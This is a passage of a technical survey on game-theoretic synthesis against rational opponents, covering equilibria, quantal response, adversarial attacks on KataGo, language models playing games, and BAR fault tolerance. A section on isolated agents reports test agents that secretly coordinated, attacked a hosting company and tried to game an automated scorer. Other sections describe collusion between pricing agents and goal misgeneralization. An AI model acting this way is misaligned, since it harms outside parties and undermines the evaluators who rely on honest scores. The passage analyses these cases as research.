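The definition of Basset and colleagues ranks this random draw below a fixed plan. They count a strategy as successful against an opponent only if it succeeds with certainty or, in a second version, with probability 1. If A draws a round from 1 to 100, it has a 1% risk of crashing into each of 100 versions of B, so the draw counts as failing against all of them. Always going in round 37 fails against only one of them and therefore dominates the draw, even though A and that version of B would crash every time. A designer who cares how likely a crash is needs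 a different comparison.

One such comparison uses regret and needs no assumption about B. The regret of a strategy is the difference between the result it achieves and the best result A could have achieved had it known B's strategy in advance. Suppose A's payoff is 1 for crossing, 0 for waiting forever, and −9 for a crash. The regret of going in a fixed round can then be as high as 10, while the regret of yielding is at most 1. Minimizing the worst regret therefore favours yielding over every plan to go in a fixed round, even though all of them are admissible.

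### Achieving one's goal whenever the other does

Chatterjee and Henzinger (2007) consider systems of several processes, each with its own specification, and call constructing all the processes co-synthesis. One of their examples is mutual exclusion, in which two processes must never use a shared resource at the same time. The crossing game is a simple case of mutual exclusion, with the crossing as the resource.

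Their answer is assume-guarantee synthesis. With φ_A and φ_B for the two vehicles' goals, a pair of strategies is a solution if

- the run of the two strategies satisfies both φ_A and φ_B,
- A's strategy satisfies φ_B → φ_A against every strategy of B, and
- B's strategy satisfies φ_A → φ_B against every strategy of A.

Each side is allowed to fail only if the other fails too. The first condition prevents both sides from satisfying their implications by making each other fail. The method automatically constructs Peterson's protocol, a classic algorithm for two processes, from the requirements for mutual exclusion.

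In the crossing game, one solution is for A to play go-first and B to play yield. Both vehicles then cross. If B uses another strategy and achieves its goal against go-first, it must have waited in round 1, so A has crossed too. If A uses another strategy and achieves its goal against yield, B can cross after it. By symmetry, it is also a solution for A to play yield and B to play go-first.

But the two solutions cannot be mixed. If A uses its plan from the first and B uses its plan from the second, both follow go-first and crash. With the opposite mix, both follow yield and wait forever. More generally, assume-guarantee synthesis accepts any two different plans from the table above. The plans B may use therefore depend on A's choice, so the designers must agree on a pair. This is no obstacle if one company builds both vehicles or a standard specifies the pair.

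Brenguier and colleagues prove that in games where the players take turns, assume-guarantee synthesis has a solution whenever assume-admissible synthesis does. The crossing game, where the players move simultaneously, has assume-guarantee solutions but no assume-admissible ones. The designer therefore has to choose between assume-guarantee synthesis, which finds solutions more often, and assume-admissible synthesis, whose solutions work without coordination.

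With more than two players, "whenever the others do" can mean whenever all the others succeed or, more strictly, whenever at least one of them does. Suppose A waits until both B and C have crossed. If B and C achieve their goals, A does too, so its strategy meets the first requirement. But if C crosses and B stays where it is forever, C achieves its goal and A does not, so the strategy fails the stricter one.

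### Opponents who would do harm if it cost them nothing

Assume-guarantee synthesis is closely related to secure equilibria, which *Games with Secure Equilibria* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jurdzinski, 2004) introduced for two players. A Nash equilibrium is secure if it remains an equilibrium when each player wants first to achieve its own goal and second to make the other fail. Neither player can then harm the other without harming itself. For two players, the assume-guarantee solutions are the secure equilibria in which both achieve their goals.

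The equilibrium in which A goes first and B yields is secure. B could stop A from crossing only by crashing into it, and A could stop B only by crashing or by never crossing itself. Now suppose that whichever vehicle crosses first can close a gate behind it without any loss to itself. If B goes first and leaves the gate open for A, this is still a Nash equilibrium because B gains nothing by closing the gate, but it is not secure because B could block A and be no worse off. The same is true if A goes first, so this version of the game has no secure equilibrium in which both vehicles cross.

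A designer can use this to test whether a system depends on goodwill. An opponent that is merely indifferent might close the gate by accident, and this would not be a mistake under the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jurdzinski also prove that the secure equilibria of a game on a graph always have a unique best payoff profile, although the game may have several Nash equilibria with different payoffs. A unique best payoff profile does not solve the coordination problem, because in the original crossing game that profile has both vehicles succeeding, which they can do in either order.

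### One opponent with several goals

Sometimes several opponents have the same owner, so *Stackelberg-Pareto Synthesis (Extended Version)* (Bruyère, Fievet and colleagues, 2022) treats the environment as a single player with several goals. The system announces its strategy σ, and the environment responds. A response is Pareto-rational if no other response to σ achieves all the same goals and at least one more. The system must achieve its own goal against every Pareto-rational response.

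Suppose B and C belong to the same delivery company, and A waits until both have crossed. B and C could crash if each followed its part of a different equilibrium. A company that plans for both would avoid this, because it can get both across. Every Pareto-rational response gets B and C across, and A can then cross.

The designer does not need to know how the company ranks its goals. If both vehicles had to be across by the end of round 1, only one could succeed. Sending either B or C first would be Pareto-rational, but sending both at once or neither would not, so A's strategy would have to work whether B or C went first.

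This assumption is weaker than equilibrium play in that it does not specify the company's priorities, but stronger in that it requires B and C to coordinate perfectly. It still requires the company to know σ. The synthesis problem is NEXPTIME-complete for most kinds of goal that Bruyère and colleagues study, but much of the difficulty comes from the number of goals, which they expect to be small in practice.

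### Logics with rationality built in

A designer can also write the assumption about rationality into the specification itself, instead of changing the synthesis problem. In *Strategy Logic*, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Piterman let formulas refer directly to strategies, much as ordinary logic refers to objects. A formula can then express what must be true if two strategies form a Nash equilibrium or a secure equilibrium. Reasoning in such a rich language is difficult. Their general decision procedure is non-elementary, which means that no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds its running time.

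Bulling, Jamroga and Dix (2008) took another approach with alternating-time temporal logic with plausibility. As Li and colleagues summarise it, a formula can specify a set of plausible strategy combinations and what to expect if the agents choose only from that set. In the crossing game, a designer could declare all Nash equilibria plausible and conclude that both vehicles will cross. If the designer instead declared all pairs of admissible strategies plausible, this would no longer follow, because the set would include the pair in which both go first. The logic does not represent the agents' preferences, so the designer has to work out separately which combinations are rational.

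Li and colleagues put the preferences into the model. Their logic, R-ATL, adds an operator ⟨⟨C⟩⟩^rat to alternating-time temporal logic. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩^rat ψ means that the members of C can guarantee ψ by using rational strategies. A strategy counts as irrational only if some alternative does strictly better against every possible opponent. This requirement is much weaker than admissibility, which rejects a strategy if some alternative is better against at least one opponent and no worse against the others.

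The difference matters if B plans to stay behind even after A has crossed. This plan is not admissible, but R-ATL does not exclude it at the start of the game, because planning to follow A is no better for B if A never crosses. Once A has crossed, crossing is strictly better for B whatever happens, so R-ATL then excludes staying.

With the preferences that Li and colleagues give their vehicles, R-ATL excludes no plans at the start of the crossing game. It would exclude a plan for B only if an alternative were better for B against every plan of A. Any alternative in which B ever goes first leads to a crash against some plan of A, and no outcome is worse for B than a crash. The only other alternative is to wait for A, but if A also waits forever, B stands still, and no other plan would do worse against that plan of A.

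R-ATL also differs from assume-admissible synthesis in that its new operator restricts only the strategies of the coalition C, while everyone else may still do anything. Anything C can guarantee rationally, it can also guarantee in the ordinary sense, but the converse may not hold. The operator therefore cannot make an unrealizable φ realizable for A's designer. Li and colleagues find that a vehicle has a rational strategy to avoid a collision in the next step, but none that ensures it will eventually cross.

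The operator is instead useful for checking whether an agent can enforce something without acting against its own interests. Model checking takes polynomial time if each agent cares only about the next state. Without that restriction, Li and colleagues expect it to take exponential time because the tool has to compare whole strategies. They plan to extend the logic to agents that assume their opponents are also minimally rational.

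### Opponents who make mistakes

All the assumptions so far draw a sharp line between strategies an opponent might use and strategies it will never use. Real agents misjudge distances, get distracted and press the wrong pedal. Quantal response is a model from economics in which agents choose better actions more often, but sometimes choose worse ones. The probability that an agent chooses action a is

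P(a) = exp(λ u(a)) / Σ exp(λ u(a′)),

where u(a) is the payoff the agent expects from a, and the sum includes every available action a′. The number λ measures how reliably the agent chooses well. If λ is 0, it chooses completely at random. As λ grows, it comes closer and closer to a best response.

Take the version of the crossing game that lasts one round, and suppose A has committed to Go. A crash is worth −9 to B, and waiting is worth 0. The probability that B goes anyway is

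P(Go) = exp(−9λ) / (1 + exp(−9λ)).

At λ = 0.5, this is about 1.1%. At λ = 1, it is about 0.012%, or about 123 crashes per million encounters. The last column shows the same calculation for a B that minds crashing much less.

| λ | Crashes per million if a crash is worth −9 to B | Crashes per million if it is worth −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| 0.5 | about 11,000 | about 378,000 |
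| 1 | about 123 | about 269,000 |
| 2 | about 0.015 | about 119,000 |

With quantal response, unlike with perfect rationality, how bad a crash is for B affects its choice even when B knows exactly what A will do. If crashing and waiting are both worth 0 to B, it drives into A half the time, whatever λ is.

These models give every action some chance of occurring as long as λ is finite, because the exponential function is always positive. Requiring A to succeed in every possible run against such a B would therefore be the same as requiring a worst-case guarantee. The designer has to decide instead how much risk is acceptable, and 123 crashes per million encounters would be far too many for a busy junction.

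The results also depend on how the model divides behavior into actions. Suppose we replace Go with two actions, "go slowly" and "go fast", both of which lead to a crash. At λ = 1, the predicted number of crashes doubles to about 247 per million, although nothing about the road or the drivers has changed.

A bigger difficulty is estimating λ. Crashes are too rare to estimate it directly, so a designer might observe B in situations where little is at stake. For example, when A yields in the one-round game, B gets 1 for going and 0 for waiting, so with λ = 1 it goes about 73% of the time. If B goes in 73 of 100 such encounters, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 64% to 82%. The λ for the lower rate predicts about 5,000 crashes per million when A goes first, and the λ for the higher rate predicts about 1 per million. More data would narrow this range, but the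 prediction would still assume that the same formula describes both B's hesitation at an empty crossing and its behaviour when another vehicle is coming.

Yield avoids most of this uncertainty. Suppose the game continues for as many rounds as necessary and B chooses again each round using the same formula. While A waits, B goes with a probability of at least 50% per round. On average, B sets off after about 1.6 rounds at λ = 0.5 and 1.4 at λ = 1, and A then follows. B's mistakes can delay A but cannot cause a crash, and A eventually crosses with probability 1 for every value of λ. B could still wait forever, but the probability of that is zero.

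## Whether learned agents behave as rational opponents

Many of the opponents a designer has to plan for are programs that learned their behaviour through training. Nobody wrote down their strategies, so the designer has to predict them. A designer who treats such a program as a rational opponent assumes that it has a stable goal, that the designer knows this goal, that the program pursues it competently, and that it acts independently of the other opponents. A guarantee that relies on all four assumptions can fail if any one of them is false.

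Researchers can test competence most cleanly in games such as Go, where everyone knows what the players are supposed to achieve.

### Strong players with cheap weaknesses

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In self-play, the agent practises against copies or earlier versions of itself. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked agents that had learned simulated robotics games through self-play. They stopped training one agent, the victim, and trained a new opponent only to beat it, using less than 3% of the training steps the victim had needed.

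In one of the games, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line that a blocker defends. The ordinary blocker won 47% of games. The new blocker never stood up but lay on the ground in contorted positions, and it won 86%.

Gleave and colleagues then hid the blocker's position from the runner. The runner now beat the new blocker in 99% of games, although it did worse than before against the ordinary one. The new blocker had therefore been winning because its posture disrupted the runner's choice of actions, not because it was in the way. Blockers that moved randomly or not at all won less than 1% of games, so odd behaviour alone was not enough. The method did not always work. In a sumo game, where a player that falls over loses, its opponents did worse than ordinary ones against two of the three victims.

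The simulated robots were not very skilled, and more skilled agents might not have had the same weakness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. The adversary was trained with less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won over 97% of games against a version that searched enough moves ahead to be superhuman. It still won 72% of games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. The adversary, which loses to amateurs, beats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring.

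KataGo's developers added positions from this attack to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others by training new adversaries against each.

| Defence | Positions searched per move by the defender | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Training on positions from known attacks, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
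| The same, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of alternately training attacker and defender | 512 | 81% |
| The same | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. The adversary won 81% of games against the defender trained for nine rounds, but only 4% when that defender searched 4,096 positions per move. Protecting the program against any fixed attack also took fairly little compute. But new attacks could still be trained, often with a small fraction of the compute used to train the defender, and most of the reliable ones were variants of the same ring.

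A designer who modelled KataGo as a rational player would predict most of its moves very well but be completely wrong in certain positions. A quantal response model based on the true value of each move would also fail in those positions, because it assigns low probability to serious mistakes, and KataGo's mistakes there are serious enough to lose the game. To predict them, the designer would need KataGo's own mistaken evaluation of the position, which the designer does not have.

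More recent tests in other games also find that strength and robustness differ. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) compares agents for a digital card game. Agents that were closely matched against each other were 28 points apart when each faced an opponent trained to beat it. This figure is a rough estimate because it comes from a single training run per agent, but it suggests that a ranking from ordinary matches can be a poor guide to worst-case performance.

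### Why training need not reach an equilibrium

Training rewards B for doing well against the partners it meets. If D is the distribution of those partners, training pushes B's strategy τ towards a maximum of its average payoff,

E_{σ∼D}[u_B(σ, τ)].

In an equilibrium, by contrast, τ must be a best response to the particular strategy σ that A uses. A strategy can do very well on average but badly against σ if σ was rare or absent in training.

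In the one-round crossing game where a crash gives B a payoff of −9, B does better to go if A yields more than 90% of the time. If 95% of B's training partners yield and B cannot tell which ones will, B learns to go. This is the best response to its training partners as a group, but B will crash into every A that does not yield.

Self-play is meant to avoid this problem by letting the partner improve along with the agent. Wang and colleagues note that idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium. In practice, an agent often learns to beat only its most recent versions. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that has been playing rock learns to play paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each version always beats the one before it and always loses to the one after it. No single version plays the equilibrium, which is to choose each option a third of the time, even though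 each option appears that often over the whole cycle.

*GARIP* (2026) measures this effect by freezing a trained agent and then training a new opponent against it. Agents trained by ordinary self-play became steadily harder to exploit in only one of six environments, a simplified form of shogi, where the new opponent won just 25% of games. Keeping the agent close to a running average of its past versions did not help there, but it made agents harder to exploit in other games, including Connect Four and Othello.

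Self-play can also leave parts of a game unexplored. If neither copy of KataGo ever builds a large ring of stones, neither loses games by misjudging one. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause of this weakness, since changing the type of neural network did not remove it. They suggest training against a more varied population of opponents.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test of several such methods in a two-player game. Nearly all the agents trained against other learning agents were harder to exploit than an agent that had learned alone. However, a dedicated opponent eventually won more than half its games against each of them, so none was close to an equilibrium.

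All these experiments use games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Gleave and colleagues chose such games because even the best possible strategy may be exploitable in a partly cooperative activity like driving. In the crossing game, B can stop a yielding A from crossing by waiting forever, but this does not mean that A chose badly. For driving, the experiments show only that a program can perform extremely well in training and still respond badly to a partner it has not encountered before.

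### Language models in games

An agent based on a large language model usually learns about a game from a written prompt rather than from training on that game. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 large language models from seven developers play 38 standard games in 51,906 trials. The rational-opponent model described their play fairly well in competitive games. They came close to the equilibrium in matching pennies, a guessing game, and bid truthfully in auctions where that is the best strategy.

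The models differed much more in the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5%. People cooperate about 37% of the time when they play a single round.

Cooperation is not always a mistake in this game. The table shows the total points for three simple strategies over ten rounds. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move.

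| Plan | Against tit-for-tat | Against a player who always defects | Against a player who always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 14 | 10 | 50 |
| Cooperate for nine rounds, then defect | 32 | 1 | 32 |
| Always cooperate | 30 | 0 | 30 |

If both players in a prisoner's dilemma know that there are ten rounds, every Nash equilibrium leads to defection throughout. Yet a player who always defects against tit-for-tat gets less than half the payoff it could get. A model that cooperates in the early rounds may therefore be responding well to a partner that is not playing an equilibrium strategy.

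In the last round, unlike in earlier rounds, defecting earns more whatever the other player does, so even the weak rationality assumption in R-ATL rules out cooperating. That assumption excludes a strategy only if some alternative is strictly better against every opponent. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round 9 and never in round 10. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round 10, so if its goal was to collect points, it was not rational even in this weak sense.

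Coordination games are closer to the problem at the crossing. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes a game in which two players want to choose the same option but disagree about which one. Language models did less well in this game than in the prisoner's dilemma, though they improved when the prompt told them to predict the other player's choice before choosing. The 25 models in Affonso's study had coordination rates between 62% and 85%. The games did not involve traffic, but even the best model's 15% failure rate would make a vehicle unusable.

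In bargaining, models have trouble using information about the other side. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) tests 13 language-model agents in simulated negotiations. All 13 gained less from their deals when the other side's behaviour contained informative cues. The strongest models' estimates of what the other side wanted did not improve over ten rounds, and some became worse. Smaller models had trouble acting on information about their counterpart even when the experimenters told them what kind they faced, whereas stronger models mainly had trouble deciding while they were still uncertain. These results are a problem for equilibrium-based guarantees, which assume that opponents correctly anticipate the system's strategy.

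### Sensitivity to wording

A rational player with a fixed goal should make the same choice no matter how the game is described. Gharagozlou (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, analyses older data on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 playing four games whose incentives stayed the same under two descriptions. The models cooperated about 31 percentage points more often when a game was described as sharing between friends than when it was described as business.

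Newer work shows that wording still affects models' choices. In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), adding numerical payoffs to descriptions of realistic scenarios shifted models' choices towards self-interest and equilibrium play. In 490 prisoner's dilemmas that consisted of payoffs alone, the vast majority of models chose the Nash equilibrium. A designer who tests B with a payoff table may therefore conclude that B is a textbook rational player, but B may behave differently at a crossing that the prompt describes in words.

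*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) multiplies all payoffs by the same positive number, which changes no best response or equilibrium. The models still changed their behaviour, and the size of the change depended strongly on the language of the prompt. Quantal response could explain some sensitivity to scale, since multiplying all payoffs by ten has the same effect as multiplying λ by ten, but it could not explain why the effect differs between languages.

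The results of such experiments also depend on the experimenters' prompts. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compares nine models with an equilibrium benchmark in 2,160 negotiations and cautions that the shares the models obtain describe their behaviour under the study's prompts, not a built-in bias. In a safety argument, the opponent is therefore the model together with its prompt, which someone else may control.

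### Goals that behaviour does not reveal

Claude Opus 4.6 may cooperate in the last round because it wants points and fails to see that defecting earns more, or it may see this but care about fairness. Affonso reports that the model's written reasoning mentions fairness and mutual benefit even in the last round, but concludes that the experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this difficulty is general. They divide an agent into a reward function R, which represents its goal, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a strategy. An observer sees only the resulting strategy τ = p(R). Many different pairs produce the same τ:

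- a perfectly rational planner, with a reward for doing exactly what τ does,
- a planner that always does the worst thing for its goal, with the opposite reward,
- a planner that ignores its goal and always produces τ, with any reward at all.

An observer cannot tell these pairs apart by collecting more observations, because the pairs agree on what the agent does in every situation. Preferring simpler explanations does not rule them out either, because Armstrong and Mindermann prove that pairs as implausible as these are about as simple as any pair that fits the behavior. The observer needs further assumptions about how the agent plans or which goals it is likely to have.

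B's goal matters when the designer has seen B in some situations and wants to predict its behaviour in others. If the designer knew B's whole strategy, they could calculate every run without knowing the goal. Suppose B has always gone first against versions of A that yield. That behaviour is consistent both with wanting to get across at some point and with wanting to be across by the end of round 1.

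If A goes first, a B with no deadline waits and follows, but a B that had to cross in round 1 has already lost, so crashing into A is one of its best responses. B may learn the deadline even if its developers didn't intend one. If its training partners always yielded, B crossed in round 1 whenever it crossed at all, so training gave it no reason to distinguish between the two goals. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but not elsewhere. The vehicles can still crash even if B is competent and A's designer has a correct proof for the goal in B's documentation. This is a bigger error than misjudging how much B minds a crash, because the designer has the wrong goal altogether.

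Goals can also change with an update. In Affonso's trials, the cooperation rate rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash, but fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. These numbers measure behaviour, so they do not prove that the goals changed, but a designer who had inferred a goal from the older model's behaviour would have made poor predictions about the newer one. Designers should therefore state which version an assumption about a learned opponent applies to, and check the assumption again after every update.

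### Opponents that coordinate

The definition of a Nash equilibrium covers only agents that deviate alone, while coalition-proof solution concepts also cover groups that deviate together. Learned agents can coordinate even without exchanging messages.

Pricing programs are the best-known case. Affonso cites evidence that Q-learning agents, which estimate each action's long-run value from experience, learn to collude. Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020) found that Q-learning pricing programs in simulated markets consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. If one cut its price, the others responded with a temporary price war and then gradually returned to the high price.

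This behaviour is compatible with equilibrium. Suppose two sellers face the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma above, with a high price as cooperation and a low price as defection. After each round, there is another with probability δ. Each seller keeps its price high until the other cuts, and then charges the low price forever. Keeping the price high is worth 3/(1 − δ) on average. Cutting it earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). The high price is therefore an equilibrium if

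3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), which is true when δ ≥ ½.

A designer who analyses a single round will predict low prices, because they are the only equilibrium of one round. The mistake is leaving repetition out of the model, not assuming that the sellers are rational. If the model included repetition, non-cooperative rational synthesis would also cover the high price, because it requires the system to succeed in every equilibrium.

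Agents can also fail together because they are alike, even if they do not communicate or share a goal. Suppose agent A asks three parked vehicles whether the crossing is clear and trusts the majority. If each is wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.7% of the time. If all three run the same program and misjudge the same scenes, the majority is wrong 5% of the time.

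### Agents that were supposed to be isolated

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had intended the agents to work in isolation, but they found a way to leave messages for one another through a shared service. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. According to METR, the agents' main motive seems to have been to understand how the automated scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

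A designer who assumed that each agent would pursue a high score on its own task would have predicted some of this. Many agents had mistakenly been given tasks that were impossible to solve properly, so deceiving the scorer was a way to pass. But some agents took part in experiments that risked their own task to produce information for the group, which is hard to explain if each agent cared only about its own score. It is less puzzling for the agents that believed they had already spoiled their chances, because under the usual definition, any action is a best response for an agent with nothing left to gain.

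The agents also wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers, and much of their joint effort went into trying to get around this check. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not implemented one. Equilibrium-based guarantees assume that opponents know the system's strategy. A designer who made that assumption would have expected the agents to cheat in a much simpler way, without needing to investigate the scorer.

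Worst-case analysis might not have done better. It covers everything the opponents can do in the model, but a model of isolated agents contains no messages between them. In the crossing game, suppose A secretly draws a round from 1 to 100 in which to go. B can move but cannot see the draw. A third vehicle, C, can see the number on A's display but cannot move. If B and C cannot communicate, the probability of a crash is at most 1%, whatever strategies they use, but if C can send B the number by radio, they can cause a crash every time.

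Isolation, like the opponents' knowledge, matters less if A's strategy is deterministic. It matters when A relies on a secret or when communication makes new actions possible. In either case, the designer should treat isolation as an assumption that needs its own evidence, just as a limit on how hard the car ahead can brake does.

METR's investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to analyse the records, and did not have all the relevant messages. The incident shows that a large number of agents can coordinate even when their developer has planned for them to work alone, but a single incident is not enough to estimate how often agents would behave this way.

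### Training agents towards equilibrium

Learned agents will plausibly come to fit the rational model better. An agent that pursues its goal inconsistently misses rewards, so further training should make it more consistent. Different developers' models had similar results in Affonso's competitive games, as one would expect if this were happening. Developers can also deliberately train agents towards an equilibrium.

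In *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) train agents to pursue goals written in temporal logic. Each agent has a formula that its runs should satisfy and a minimum probability of satisfying it. An algorithm translates the formula into a small automaton that follows each run and records whether the formula is true at the end. The agent gets a reward of 1 if the formula is true and 0 otherwise, so its average reward equals the probability that it satisfies the formula. The agents learn by playing, without a model of their environment.

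Adalat and colleagues prove that one learning method, Nash-Q, converges to a subgame-perfect equilibrium under certain conditions. The method estimates what each combination of actions is worth, finds a Nash equilibrium of the resulting one-step game, and uses its payoffs to improve the estimates for earlier steps. The proof requires that the agents keep trying all the relevant actions and that a small error in the estimates never makes the method switch to an equilibrium with very different payoffs.

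Nash-Q finished on only one of eight test tasks, a small coordination game, and ran out of time after 96 hours on the others. The other learning methods did quite well, although they have no general guarantee of convergence. Adalat and colleagues tested for stability by training each agent further while holding the others fixed. In seven of the eight tasks, the agents' gains in probability of success added up to less than 0.05. In the eighth, a game about harvesting a shared resource, they added up to about 0.21.

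Adalat and colleagues acknowledge that such a limited search cannot certify an equilibrium. The search continues training from the agent's current strategy with the same learning method, so it could miss the sort of weakness that Wang and colleagues found in KataGo with a specially designed attack. The estimates of success are also too imprecise to rule out rare accidents. With 1,000 test runs, the 95% confidence interval extends about 4.3 percentage points either side of the estimate. If none of the runs ended in a crash, this method would show only that the probability of a crash was below about 4.3%. A bound designed for rare events would lower this limit to about 0.3%, which is still far too high for a vehicle.

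The method also trains all the agents together, so each learns to play its part in the same equilibrium. Two companies that trained their vehicles separately could reach different equilibria. Adalat and colleagues rank equilibria by the agents' total expected reward, then by the reward of the agent that does worst. In the crossing game, A going first and B going first tie on both measures, so separately trained vehicles could again both go first and crash.

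### What greater competence changes

As an agent becomes more competent, it gets closer to a best response for its own goal. How much this helps A depends on that goal. If B wants to cross unharmed and correctly anticipates A, a more competent B is safer because it makes fewer mistakes when it should wait.

If B's goal is ¬φ, the negation of A's specification φ, then a perfectly competent B is a worst-case opponent. Any strategy of B that makes A's strategy σ violate φ achieves B's goal and is therefore a best response. So σ is safe against all of B's best responses only if it is safe against everything B could do. KataGo's adversaries are an imperfect example of such an opponent. They play poor Go by ordinary standards, but researchers trained them only to beat KataGo.

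The language-model experiments do not suggest that models consistently move closer to the textbook equilibrium of always defecting as they become more capable. In Affonso's trials, GPT-5 Nano, a small model, came closest to that equilibrium, while the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Anthropic's smaller models cooperated about 40% of the time and its most capable ones about 70%. A larger model may analyse the game better and still act in ways the designer did not predict, because it pursues a goal other than points or predicts its partner's behaviour differently than the designer assumed.

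More competent agents are also more likely to find actions the designer left out of the model. Less capable agents would probably not have discovered a way to communicate through a shared service, let alone organised hundreds of others. When opponents are more capable, the designer can rely somewhat more on the assumption that they pursue their goals well. But the designer needs stronger evidence of what those goals are and that the agents act independently, because a capable agent can do more damage if the designer is wrong about either. The designer also has to look harder for missing actions, whether the guarantee assumes worst-case or rational opponents.

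## Populations with both rational and arbitrary agents

In a large population, a rationality assumption can fail even if nearly every agent pursues goals that the designer knows, because a few may be broken, hacked or hostile. Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, cite studies of a mixed population, the users of the file-sharing network Gnutella. Almost 70% of users shared no files, and the top 1% of sharing computers supplied nearly half of the responses. Refusing to share is rational for a user who only wants files, because it saves bandwidth and does not limit what that user can download. The users who do share must therefore want something besides files or be acting irrationally.

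### The Byzantine-Altruistic-Rational model

Engineers of distributed systems, in which several computers work together over a network, traditionally divide the computers into correct ones, which follow the protocol, and Byzantine ones, which may do anything. Many problems become unsolvable once more than a third of the computers are Byzantine. If selfish users count as Byzantine, a network like Gnutella is far over that limit. But if the designer accounts only for selfish users, a single broken computer can invalidate the guarantee.

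Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005), in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, therefore use three classes, whose initials give the BAR model its name.

| Class | What its members may do |
|---|---|
| Byzantine | Anything, including acting together to cause as much harm as possible |
| Altruistic | Only what the protocol prescribes, even if something else would pay better |
| Rational | Deviate from the protocol if and only if this increases their benefit after costs |

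A protocol is BAR-tolerant if it keeps its safety and liveness guarantees for all non-Byzantine computers, even when rational ones deviate in their own interest. A stricter kind of protocol also makes it best for every rational computer to follow the protocol exactly.

Aiyer and colleagues prove that a protocol is of the stricter kind in two steps. They first assume that every non-Byzantine computer follows the protocol, and prove the guarantees against up to f Byzantine computers. They then prove that no rational computer gains by deviating alone. For every message in the protocol, they check that a computer gains nothing by leaving it out, changing it, sending it early or late, or adding another. Altruistic computers follow the protocol by definition, so the guarantees from the first step hold when all three classes are present.

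In the protocol by Aiyer and colleagues, computers take turns proposing a command, and the others may have to either pass it on or report that it never arrived. A selfish computer would send whichever message was shorter, so the protocol makes the report as long as the longest possible command. A proposer that was too slow still has an interest in getting its command accepted, so the protocol excludes it from that decision. This exclusion raises the minimum number of computers needed to tolerate f Byzantine ones from the usual 3f + 1 to 3f + 2.

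They used this protocol to build a service in which users back up one another's files. The prototype backed up 100 MB to ten computers in under four minutes, and users could recover the data even if three computers failed.

The proof requires rational users to value the service far more than what they give up for it, expect the worst from the Byzantine computers, follow any protocol that is a Nash equilibrium, and not collude. Two users who cheat together count toward the Byzantine limit f.

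### Groups that deviate together

Abraham and colleagues count colluding agents separately. They use k for the largest group of rational agents that may deviate together, and t for the number of agents that may do anything, perhaps because the designer does not know their goals. Let s be the strategies that a protocol assigns to all n agents. In the definition given by Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2007), in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, s is (k, t)-robust if, for every set T of at most t agents and whatever they do,

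- every agent outside T gets at least as much as it would if everyone followed s, and
- no group K of at most k other agents can deviate, even with T's help, so that every member of K gets more than it would by keeping to s while T does the same.

The first condition is called t-immunity. A stronger version of the second condition rules out any deviation that benefits even one member of K. This covers groups that one member controls, for instance by hacking the others' computers.

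If k = 1 and t = 0, the set T is empty and the first condition is trivial. The second condition then requires that no agent gains by deviating alone, so (1, 0)-robustness is the same as Nash equilibrium. At the other extreme, immunity with t = n − 1 is a worst-case guarantee for each agent's payoff.

A Nash equilibrium can fail for larger values. For example, suppose three vehicles use the same crossing every morning, and each can keep to an agreed order or push in.

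| Vehicles that push in | Payoff to each of them | Payoff to each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2 |
| One | 1 | 0 |
| Two | 3 | 0 |
| Three | −9 | – |

Keeping to the order is a Nash equilibrium because a vehicle that pushes in alone gets 1 instead of 2. It fails for k = 2 because two vehicles that push in together get 3 each. It also fails for t = 1, since a single vehicle that pushes in, for whatever reason, reduces the others' payoffs from 2 to 0.

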